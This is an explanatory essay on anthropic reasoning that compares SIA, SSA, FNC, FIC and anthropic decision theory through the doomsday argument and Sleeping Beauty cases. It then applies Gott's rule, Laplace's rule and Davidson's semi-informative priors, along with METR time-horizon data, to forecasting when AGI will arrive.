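Adelstein imagines a googolplex of eggs, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. You have just hatched. Your own egg was far more likely to hatch if they all did, so you should favor that hypothesis. This would clearly be right if everyone had spent a few seconds in the egg thinking about the odds, and Adelstein doesn't see how those few seconds could make a difference. Since people who never exist are like eggs that never hatch, he concludes that the philosopher reasons correctly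 too.

The last step is weak because an unhatched egg is a real object that could have become you, and it isn't obvious that there is any equivalent for people who never exist. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes a similar distinction with wolves. Suppose a forest contains a pack of either five or ten wolves, with equal probability, and a guide who would have shown you a wolf in either case shows you one. You learn nothing about the pack's size. If instead both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, it probably belongs to the larger pack. Burock thinks the physicists' theories are like the first case, since only one of them is true. A believer in SIA will answer that nobody guaranteed us a place in the universe as the guide guaranteed you a wolf. This is the same disagreement as the one between Olum's two experiments, and the new examples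 don't resolve it.

Adelstein's other replies are more modest. One, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you are 90 percent confident in it and would otherwise think the two theories equally likely, your confidence in the crowded theory is about 95 percent, and the experiment is well worth running. This reply makes the philosopher less obnoxious, but it does so by having him doubt SIA.

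He also follows Carlsmith in arguing that SSA leads to similar presumption. Suppose archeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived, all of them just like us. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, since we would then be surprisingly late among humans. With one quadrillion such people, the factor against the archeologists' finding would be more than 8,000. That is much less than a trillion, but it grows with the number of prehistoric people.

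Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, try to keep part of SIA without the presumption. They reject SIA as a way of choosing between theories, but within a single theory they weight each possible universe by the number of observers in your situation. In their example, a theory gives a probability of 1/3 to a universe with one person in your exact state of mind, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe with two such people, only one of whom is about to have a heart attack. The expected number of people like you is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, and the expected number about to have a heart attack is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Your risk is therefore 1 ÷ (5/3), or 60 percent.

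By the same formula, Beauty's probability for heads is 1/3, since her coin is a chance event within a known theory. The compromise depends heavily on what counts as one theory. Azhar and colleagues would have to agree with the presumptuous philosopher if the physicists' two universes were the possible results of a single random event at the beginning of time, but they would disagree with him if separate theories described the same two universes with the same people in them.

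### Adam, Eve and the deer

Bostrom's cases against SSA involve Adam and Eve, the first two humans. In one, a serpent tells them that they can have sex without worrying about pregnancy. If they had a child, they would have billions of descendants, and they would then be extraordinarily unlikely to be the first two people. The serpent concludes that they will almost certainly not have a child.

In another, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve have a foolproof way to conceive, and they resolve to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose the ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000, and that having a child would bring the total number of humans to ten billion. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, the likelihood of being Adam is 1/2 if the deer comes and 1 in ten billion if it doesn't. Adam should therefore be almost certain that the deer will come, because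 the odds in its favor are (1/10,000 × 1/2) to 1/10,000,000,000, or about 500,000 to 1.

Bostrom replies that Adam has no power over the deer. On his view, Adam is right to expect the deer given what he knows, and almost anyone else who reasoned this way about their place in history would do well. Any method will sometimes mislead people in very unusual positions. Adelstein says this answers the wrong complaint. A rule that told people to expect heads whenever they felt lucky would be bad because the expectation is unreasonable, however the coin landed, and he thinks Adam's expectation is just as unreasonable. Bostrom's theory also allows Adam's reference class to exclude his descendants, which would remove his reason to expect the deer, but then the doomsday argument can fail for the same reason.

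Milan Ćirković compares the story to a time traveler who sets out to kill his grandfather. We should expect something to stop the traveler, and Adam should likewise expect that he and Eve won't carry out their plan. Adelstein objects that it would be odd for Adam to doubt his own intentions because of how many descendants he would have. He also describes a bomb that will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 out of the numbers from 1 to 50, in a world where humanity faces few other threats. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people in total, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2 percent to about 95 percent.

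SIA avoids this because the extra weight it gives to the crowded future cancels the effect of being early. But it has a similar implication about the past. Suppose that a poker game was played a century ago, and that many more people would come to exist only if it produced a long run of royal flushes. Someone who accepts SIA and knows this should be confident that the run occurred. Adelstein finds this acceptable because we often infer unlikely past events from their effects, as when we conclude that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Whether it is acceptable depends on whether our existence is an effect that the poker game made more likely, and SIA's defenders and critics disagree about that.

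### Must every rival accept the doomsday argument?

Adelstein's most ambitious claim is that anyone who rejects SIA is committed to the doomsday argument. If a larger total population doesn't make your existence more likely, then before you know your birth rank, you have no reason to favor the long future because of its size. Learning that you were born early then favors the short future, just as it does under SSA. Only giving the long future extra weight beforehand could cancel this effect, and that amounts to accepting SIA.

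To answer anyone who replies that future people aren't in our reference class, Adelstein imagines an Adam who doesn't know who he is or when he lives. In a simplified version, God will toss 20 fair coins. If they all land heads, Adam will be the only human ever. Otherwise, God will create Eve and ten billion people will live. Without SIA, Adam initially thinks the ten-billion-person history is about a million times likelier, and that he would have a one in ten billion chance of being first in it. Then a voice tells him that he is the first human. He must now be about 10,000 to 1 confident that the 20 fair coins will all land heads.

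*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2021) describes a rule that helps show a gap in the argument. Under this rule, called compartmentalized conditionalization, you update only on the fact that somebody has your evidence. Somebody is the first human in both histories, so Adam should keep his original odds after hearing the voice. Somebody has your birth rank whether humanity's future is long or short, so your rank doesn't favor either. The rule therefore avoids the doomsday argument, though it isn't SIA.

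There are objections to this rule, though. Adelstein points out that if learning you are late would prove that the population is large, learning you are early must be at least some evidence that it is small. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case with three people and a fair coin. On heads, one person sees a red light and two see green, while on tails, two see red and one sees green. If you see red, tails should be twice as likely as heads, but the rule gives tails a probability of only 1/2 because somebody sees red in either case.

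They also describe a case where there is either one person or two, with equal probability, and everyone tosses a coin. Before the toss, the rule gives you a probability of 1/2 of being alone. Afterwards it gives 2/5 whether you got heads or tails, so you can predict before the toss that your probability will fall.

Another response is to deny that we should reason from a state of ignorance we were never in. Azhar and colleagues make predictions from everything the observer believes at the time, which for us already includes roughly where we are in human history. They leave the doomsday argument for later work, but their rule doesn't require starting from ignorance about birth rank. Adelstein's argument therefore works against rivals that apply ordinary conditioning to someone who starts out not knowing their rank, including SSA with a fixed class of all humans. Other rivals can avoid the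 argument, but they have to give up ordinary conditioning or explain why the ignorant Adam's case has no bearing on ours.

### A result that holds under every rule

Isaacs and colleagues also prove two theorems about the multiverse, the hypothesis that our universe is one of many. The theorems cover both SIA and SSA, so they give no reason to prefer one rule to the other. People might mistake the theorems' conclusion, that our existence favors a larger reality, for support for SIA.

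Their example starts with a probability of 2/3 that there is one universe and 1/3 that there are four. Each universe is a single room, equally likely to be any of four colors, and you find yourself in a black one. They first suppose that every universe contains one observer, and then that each has a one-in-ten chance of containing one. The second case represents fine-tuning, the idea that most possible values of the constants of nature would make life impossible. The table shows how much your evidence multiplies the odds of four universes against one.

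| Rule | Every universe has an observer | One universe in ten has an observer |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| SSA | 1 | about 3.4 |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | about 2.7 | about 3.8 |

Under SSA, the factor is (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, where p is the chance that a universe contains an observer and n is the number of universes in the multiverse. The factor equals 1 when p is 1 and approaches n as p approaches 0, because a single universe would then probably have contained no observers.

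The first theorem assumes that universes are independent of one another, that our evidence depends only on what happens in our own, and that we know at least one observer exists. It also requires the rule to treat two possible worlds alike if the observers in them have the same evidence. Any such rule favors a multiverse of n universes over a single one whenever n is more than 1 and less than 1/p. The presumptuous philosopher is therefore only partly a problem for SIA, since any such rule takes our existence to favor more places for observers to arise when observers are rare enough. SIA is unusual because it favors them just as strongly when observers are common.

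### Infinite populations

Under SIA, a hypothesis with infinitely many observers in your situation gains infinitely more weight than any with finitely many. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out that a believer in SIA should therefore be certain that the universe is infinite, unless that is logically impossible. This holds whether they initially gave an infinite universe a probability of one in two or one in a trillion.

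Adelstein accepts this and also argues that SIA supports the existence of every possible person. He notes that some philosophers believe in a reality that large for other reasons, such as that every possible world is real or that a good God would create everyone who could exist. These views give the conclusion some support outside SIA, but they don't make certainty reasonable. If SIA lets one person's existence outweigh any amount of astronomical evidence for a finite universe, that seems to me a serious objection to it, just as ruling out huge populations was a serious objection to SSA.

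The more practical problem is that once every remaining hypothesis has infinitely many people like you, you can no longer compare the hypotheses by counting those people. Proportions also become ambiguous, because they depend on the order in which you count. Half of all whole numbers are even if you count them in their usual order, but only a third are if you list two odd numbers after each even one, though both lists contain every number. Cosmologists call their version of this the measure problem. Isaacs and colleagues set it aside in their main examples, and Azhar and colleagues do so throughout their paper.

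Comparing the number of people like you in a given volume of space instead would require another assumption. It would also remove the reason for being certain that the universe is infinite, since an infinite universe need not be more densely populated than a finite one. SIA therefore favors infinite worlds but provides no way to calculate probabilities in them.

### Full non-indexical conditioning

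Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) does not assume that you are a random observer. You update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere, but not on the fact that you are that observer.

Brewer and colleagues apply FNC to a woman called Alice. Each observer has a tiny probability ε of having exactly her memories. If there are M observers, the probability that at least one of them is Alice is 1 − (1 − ε)^M, which is close to Mε as long as Mε is small. Doubling the number of observers therefore roughly doubles the probability that she exists, so FNC usually agrees with SIA. Beauty's experiences will differ slightly from one waking to the next, so the probability that someone has exactly her present experiences is ε on heads and almost 2ε on tails, which makes her a thirder. In the doomsday case, only the person with your birth rank can have your memories,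 and both futures include that person, so your rank doesn't favor either.

FNC is compartmentalized conditionalization applied to a complete set of memories, and Isaacs and colleagues show what can follow from such detailed evidence. Suppose you start out thinking that the chance of a multiverse with 10^100 universes is one in a million. You then read a 410-page book of random letters. Anyone reading that particular book is extremely unlikely, but almost 10^100 times likelier in the multiverse. Your probability that there is no multiverse therefore falls to about one in 10^94. Eating a particular sandwich could have a similar effect, so the presumptuous philosopher problem recurs with everyday experiences as evidence.

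The opposite problem appears in even larger universes. Once M is much greater than 1/ε, every hypothesis makes it almost certain that someone has your exact memories, so further observations no longer help you choose between hypotheses. This is Bostrom's thermometer objection. FNC gives sensible answers only between these extremes, in a universe too small for you to have duplicates.

### Can we refuse to assume typicality?

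Hartle and Srednicki would update only on the fact that our data exist at least once, and they treat any claim that we are typical as an additional hypothesis. Azhar and colleagues object that science has never restricted itself to what we know for certain. In their textbook example, one urn holds 2 white balls and 8 black, and another holds 8 white and 2 black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball. The probability that they picked the first urn falls from 1/2 to 1/5. If we used only the certain fact that the urn contains at least one white ball, the probability would stay at 1/2, because we already knew that both urns do.

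They also answer the story about Jupiter, in which assuming we are typical seemed to show that the planet is uninhabited. They agree that this inference would be absurd, because we have never been unsure whether we were human or jovian. In their version, everyone lives on Earth and some people may carry an undetectable "jovian" gene. On one theory there are 1,000 carriers for every non-carrier, and on the other there are no carriers. A patient takes a drug that cures carriers and makes everyone else worse, and she gets worse. Under the first theory, the chance of that result was only 1 in 1,001, so she has good evidence against it.

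This argument supports assuming that we are typical of a group of people who can't tell which member of the group they are. We can tell that we are not AIs, so it doesn't support assuming that we are typical of all humans and AIs.

Azhar and colleagues also give a counting argument for assuming typicality. If many observers in the same state of mind measure the same constant of nature and all assume that they are typical, most will draw roughly the right conclusion, whereas most will be wrong if they all assume that their instruments read 10 percent too high. Azhar and colleagues add that anyone free to choose how untypical we are could make a theory predict almost anything. In a large enough universe, someone measures the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 5 degrees, and a theorist could declare that we should expect to be that person. The choice needs some constraint, and Hartle and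 Srednicki's approach provides very little.

### Full indexical conditioning

Brewer and colleagues like Neal's use of all the evidence but want to avoid his preference for crowded universes. In their rule, full indexical conditioning (FIC), the data are that Alice exists and that she is the one selected from all the observers. The likelihood is the product of two terms:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists).

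The first term is FNC, and the second works like SSA. A thought experiment is meant to explain the selection without a cosmic lottery. In it, a professor writes a program that analyzes its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will use the program, so each has a probability of 1/N of being the user.

For the doomsday argument, let N be the total number of humans and k Alice's birth rank. If N is less than k, nobody has rank k, so the likelihood is zero. If N is at least k, someone has rank k, and that person has the rest of Alice's characteristics with probability ε. The first term is then ε and the second is 1/N, so the likelihood is ε/N. Since ε is the same for all these values of N, only the factor 1/N affects how they compare, and the doomsday argument holds.

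FIC therefore shares the difficulties of SSA. It implies that Adam should expect his deer to appear. If Beauty's reference class contains only her own wakings, the likelihood is ε × 1 on heads and 2ε × 1/2 on tails. These are equal, so she is a halfer. On learning that it is Monday, she becomes 2/3 confident of heads, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. Brewer and colleagues would call Adam's data misleading, as any fair sample can be.

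Their result about life in the universe is more attractive. Let N now be the number of places where life could start, rather than the number of humans. Life arises at each place with probability θ and, if it does, leads to conscious observers with probability φ. Under FNC the likelihood is about Nθφε, which keeps rising as life becomes more common. If Alice starts by giving equal probability to each power of ten for θ, down to some very small limit, FNC makes her 99.9 percent sure that θ is above one in a thousand, just because she exists.

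FIC removes this effect. If M observers exist, Alice exists with probability εM and is selected with probability 1/M, so the product is ε for any M of at least 1. (As before, the universe has to be small enough that she has no duplicates.) All that remains is the probability that there is at least one observer. The chance that a given place produces none is 1 − θφ, so the chance that all N places fail is (1 − θφ)^N, and the likelihood is proportional to

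1 − (1 − θφ)^N.

With a million places, this factor is about 0.001 if θφ is one in a billion, 0.63 if it is one in a million, and practically 1 if it is one in a thousand. So our existence is evidence against life being so rare that nobody would have arisen anywhere, but it is almost no evidence about how common life is beyond that. SSA gives the same result in the multiverse example, where the factor has the same form.

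Brewer and colleagues apply FIC to two other facts about our position. The first is that life seems to have appeared on Earth within about half a billion years. They find that this somewhat supports the idea that life starts easily, but leaves pessimistic possibilities open. The second is that we live around a Sun-like star, although small red dwarfs are much more numerous. This counts against red dwarfs hosting the great majority of observers, but they could still host about as many as Sun-like stars do. Most observers around red dwarfs could also live in the distant future, unless we think that life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star.

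### Does a large enough reference class solve the problem?

Brewer and colleagues claim that a large enough reference class leaves the conclusions unchanged. They base this on the rule for nested classes, under which a broader class only adds a factor for an extra question. For example, a Welsh woman who treats herself as a draw from the United Kingdom and North America learns about the Welsh share of the UK and also about the UK's share of the combined total.

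This works for the form of the likelihood, but the final probabilities can still change. A reference class of all humans should already be large enough for a question about the number of humans. Yet if 10^20 other minds exist whatever humans do, adding them to the class nearly eliminates the doomsday argument's factor of 1,000, as Olum's objection showed.

The rule for nested classes shows where the difference comes from. The factor 1/(humans) is 1,000 times smaller in the crowded future. If the number of other minds is fixed, the human share of all minds is almost 1,000 times larger in that future, so the two factors nearly cancel. They would not cancel if we thought the human share was independent of the human total. Brewer and colleagues say that such quantities usually depend on each other, and that the data can then affect beliefs about quantities that don't appear in the likelihood.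 The choice of reference class may become a choice about priors, but we still have to make it, and here it determines whether the doomsday argument has any force.

It is also unclear what the class can include. In the earlier example with 99 rocks, anyone who asks how many rocks there are apparently needs a class that includes rocks. Being a person would then favor heads by 100 to 1, which is plainly wrong. One possible reason to leave the rocks out is that no rock could use the professor's program. But that would limit the class to possible users, and we would need to know which animals and AI systems qualify.

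### Acting without choosing a probability

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) avoids the question of which observer you probably are. You identify all the decisions linked to yours, meaning those that will match it because the same reasoning produces them. You then choose as if you controlled them all, using only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a coupon for x dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys at one waking, she buys at every waking. On heads she loses x once. On tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she adds up the gains, the expected result is

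1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below 2/3 of a dollar. That is what a thirder would pay for a single coupon, since she thinks tails has a probability of 2/3. If Beauty averages the gains over her wakings, the expected result is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

so she pays up to half a dollar, as a halfer would. She gives the coin a probability of 1/2 in both calculations. The difference comes from whether having two wakings on tails doubles the importance of what happens there.

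Adding the gains is the natural choice for Beauty, because she receives all the money herself. It is less obviously right when the coin toss determines how many separate people exist. Someone who cares about the total gain of all her copies will act like a believer in SIA, and someone who cares about their average gain will act like a believer in SSA, even if neither is wrong about the facts.

Beauty can mistakenly count the second waking twice. A thirder who gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also adds up the gains from both wakings would pay up to 4/5 of a dollar for each coupon. At any price between 2/3 and 4/5 of a dollar, she would lose money on average if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. A halfer who adds up her gains and a thirder who looks at one coupon at a time will pay the same price, so betting arguments don't settle what Beauty should believe.

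Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that when we are unsure only of where we are among observers, reason never compels us to assign particular probabilities to the possible locations. She thinks that, from a practical point of view, such probabilities only express our goals.

When ADT is applied to the doomsday argument, the right decision depends on what we want for the people whose decisions are linked to ours. That may be enough for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. It doesn't give a forecaster a new estimate of how likely extinction is, because ADT starts from the ordinary probability and never adjusts it for our place among observers.

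## Predicting AI timelines from how long AI research has lasted

The doomsday argument can also be made with years instead of births. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott introduced this version in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and meant it to apply to almost anything with a beginning and an end. Applied to AI research, it uses the age of the field to forecast when the field will reach its goal.

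### Gott's rule

Suppose a process lasts T years in total and you come across it when it is t years old. If you arrived at a random moment of its life, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The process will last at least another x years only if T is at least t + x, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + x). The chance of that is

t/(t + x).

The chance that a process of present age t will last more than x longer is 97.5 percent when x = t/39 and 2.5 percent when x = 39t. Its remaining life therefore has a 95 percent chance of falling between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. The process has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. For our species, which Gott takes to be 200,000 years old, the 95 percent range is 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

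Most histories of AI research start with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes the field 70 years old. The chance that it goes on for at least ten more years without reaching its goal is 70/80, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/80, or 12.5 percent. The 95 percent range for the time remaining runs from less than two years to more than 2,700, and success is as likely before 2096 as after it.

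The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from the industrial revolution in 1800, the chance for the next ten years is about 4 percent. It rises to 28 percent if we count from 2000, and to 42 percent from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

The forecast also depends on what we count as success. The rule only gives the chance that the search for AGI will end, so the 12.5 percent includes the chance that it ends in a ban or a catastrophe. The rule also gives the same forecast for easy and hard goals. Since 1956, researchers have arguably been trying to build an AI that can do every office job, and also one that can do every office job for a dollar a day. Neither exists yet. The cheaper version can't arrive before the more expensive one, so if both have the same chance of arriving by every date, they must arrive together, which nobody has any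 reason to believe.

### From Laplace's rule to semi-informative priors

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumed that, before any trials, every value of that chance was equally likely. After n trials with the same outcome, his rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial will have the other outcome. We get the same answer if we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then take the fraction of trials with that other outcome.

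Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, began by applying this rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year of research as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036.

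After n failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m) that the next m trials also fail. Without the added 1s, this is Gott's formula. After 70 yearly failures, Laplace's rule gives a 12.3 percent chance of success in the next ten years. Dividing the same 70 years into shorter trials brings the result closer to Gott's 12.5 percent.

Davidson rejects the result because the rule would have been too optimistic at the start. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within one year and a 91 percent chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. It would have been 99 percent with one-month trials and 83 percent with two-year trials. A forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. Gott's rule has the same fault, since on the field's second day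 it would have made success within ten years almost certain.

Davidson's replacement for Laplace's rule has four inputs: the starting date, the definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule sets the first-trial probability at 1/2. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson calls the result a "semi-informative" prior because it draws on common sense and the history of technology but ignores how close researchers seem to be to success.

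With a first-trial probability of 1/N and one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Davidson's central value was 1/300 per year, so 64 years without success only reduced the yearly chance to 1/364. This is equivalent to adding about 300 years to the age of the field in Gott's formula, and it gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compared AGI with other kinds of project, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples of such technologies took a median of 75 years. He favored probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100 but described all the arguments for this range as fairly weak.

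He also defined trials by effort instead of time. One version counts each 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and another counts percentage increases in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would take place before 2036. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by then.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
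|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30 percent and put the other 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He arrived at an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036 and 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

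In 2021, Davidson thought that his method overestimated the chance of AGI in the next few years, because it ignored how far the systems of the time were from AGI. If we update only the number of years without AGI, the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 now gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years. This is probably too low, because it ignores how much AI has improved since 2021.

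### Random moments and random observers

Gott's 1993 paper assumes that "you are a random intelligent observer", but his formula requires that you live at a random moment. The two assumptions give the same prediction only if about the same number of observers live in every year. For humanity, Gott's formula gives an even chance that our species lasts at least another 200,000 years. If we count births instead, with 117 billion so far and about 135 million a year from now on, there is an even chance that births stop within about 870 years.

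The same choice arises for AI. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, notes that people who wonder when AGI will arrive become more common as it approaches. If their number doubles every five years until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever wonders will do so in the last five years. A random member of this group should then expect AGI within about five years rather than 70. But this assumes that interest keeps growing until AGI arrives, and whether it will is part of what a forecaster wants to know.

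The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels forecasts that start from a random observer, including Gott's forecast for the species and the forecast from birth rank. It also cancels the forecast that starts from a random person wondering about AGI, because more people will wonder about AGI if it takes longer to arrive, and SIA gives more weight to hypotheses with more such people.

Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors start from a prior belief about how hard AGI is and rule out the years in which it did not arrive. They don't assume that we are random observers. The number of people who have our evidence in 2026 is the same whether AGI takes ten more years or a thousand, so SIA doesn't change this kind of forecast. Nor would it cancel a forecast of extinction that treated each year as a trial. SIA cancels only the argument that treats us as random humans and infers that humanity will end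 early.

### Tests on shows, leaders and dogs

Gott first tried his method on the Berlin Wall, which he saw in 1969, when it was eight years old. It came down 20 years later. According to *How to Predict Everything*, this success led him to write up the method.

He reports larger tests in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007). On May 27, 1993, the day his first paper came out, he found 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway and asked each theater how long its show had been open. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within the 95 percent limits. He also tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. It was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one still undecided, so it succeeded in 94.55 percent of the decided cases.

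The theater result is less impressive than it sounds, because the limits are so far apart. *Marisol* had been open for seven days, so the limits on its remaining run were about four hours and nine months, and it closed after ten more days. The result for leaders is very close to what the rule predicts, but almost any steady population would have produced it. If shows open and close at a steady rate, the ones running on an ordinary date will be spread evenly from the beginning of their runs to the end, whatever makes them close. The tests confirm that May 27, 1993 was an ordinary day for theaters and governments, but they don't show whether 2026 is an ordinary moment in the history of AI research.

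Gott accepts that his rule works only if the observer arrives at an ordinary moment. He would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since the guests are there to see it begin. Someone who takes up AI forecasting because of a recent breakthrough also hasn't arrived at a random moment, though it is harder to say which way that biases the forecast.

The physicist Carlton Caves has been the rule's most persistent critic. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he accepts that the rule contains some truth but denies that it works for everything. He imagines walking into a stranger's 50th birthday party. Gott's rule gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. The rule fails here because it ignores what we know about how long people live.

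Caves also proposed a test on 24 dogs that belonged to members of his department. Gott expected the 95 percent limits to hold for at least 22 of them. The likely exceptions were two puppies, which could easily live more than 39 times as long as they already had. Gott replied that the rule works for a random dog or for the whole group, but that nobody should apply it only to the youngest or oldest dogs, because they are special by definition. He also calculated that it would succeed for 96 percent of the people alive in 1993, but less often for the very young and the very old.

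This reply concedes most of Caves's point. The 95 percent figure is an average over processes of every age, but anyone who uses the rule knows the age of the process they are applying it to. The figure applies to that process only if they can't tell whether it is young or old for its kind. We can tell with dogs but mostly can't with AI research, although Davidson's examples from the history of technology give us some idea. The rule therefore suits AI research better than it suits a birthday party.

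Caves and another critic, P. Buch, raised a different problem, which Gott discusses using a puzzle about trams. A traveler arrives in a strange town and sees a tram numbered 100. If she starts with a prior in which the probability of n trams is proportional to 1/n, she should think there is an even chance that the town has at least 200. Now suppose she sees the tram in her hometown. People are more likely to come from large towns, in proportion to their size, and the critics say that this cancels the evidence from the low number. Similarly, long processes are more likely than short ones to be under way when we look. Gott agrees that the effects cancel for someone with real data on town sizes, but says they don't for someone who starts with the vague 1/n prior. His defense therefore depends on the choice of prior, which Davidson tried to make explicit.

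In 2006, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland criticized details of Gott's argument but defended its central idea, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to have longer left. Gott accepts that more information allows a better forecast. When his paper came out, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and Gott's rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. The record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit on terms and the chances of re-election and early departure narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more.

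### Applying the argument to itself

Peter Landsberg and Jeff Dewynne objected in 1997 that if we can predict how long a species will last from its age, we should be able to do the same for a theory. Gott's rule is now 33 years old. Its own formula gives a chance of 33/5,133, or less than 1 percent, that people will still be using it in 5,100 years. That period is the lower limit of its forecast for humanity, so the rule will probably be out of use before the forecast can come true. Landsberg and Dewynne saw this as a paradox because they assumed that a theory falls out of use only if it is wrong.

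However, people can also stop using a correct idea because they lose interest in it or find a better way to express it. The formula doesn't predict which of these endings will occur, just as it doesn't predict whether AI research will end in success or a ban. So the objection doesn't refute the rule, but it is another example of how little we can learn from its forecasts about what will happen.

A humorous version, *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), counts 44 mentions of the doomsday argument in 16 years on the forum LessWrong and estimates a median date of 2041 for the mentions to stop. It also cites Alexey Turchin, who counted from 1993 and calculated an even chance that people who take the argument seriously will have disappeared by 2043. More seriously, Turchin argues that Brandon Carter, who discovered the doomsday argument, could not treat himself as a random member of the group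 that knew about it, because its discoverer has to come first. For the same reason, nobody at the Dartmouth workshop could have used the age of AI research to predict when it would succeed.

### Direct evidence on the pace of AI

Davidson intended his prior for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns only how much labor and computing power went into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. Real forecasters can also use evidence about what AI systems do.

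The research organization METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks have reached 27 hours and are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, horizons would reach a full working year in less than two years. Gott's rule gives the search for AGI a less than 3 percent chance of ending in that time. A year-long horizon on software tasks would not necessarily mean AGI, but Gott's rule cannot take the trend into account.

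The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time too, but the analysis could not test this.

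Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in METR's chart represented less progress than it seemed to, but current models are well past 30 minutes.

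A larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those found at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A constant 33-fold gap would put ordinary work about a year and a half behind METR's trend, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. Models also do worse on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. The newest models came close. METR rated them "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

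AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that the rate of progress has roughly doubled since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz says that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published assessment. If AI does the work of researchers, trials in Davidson's sense accumulate much faster than the number of human researchers would suggest.

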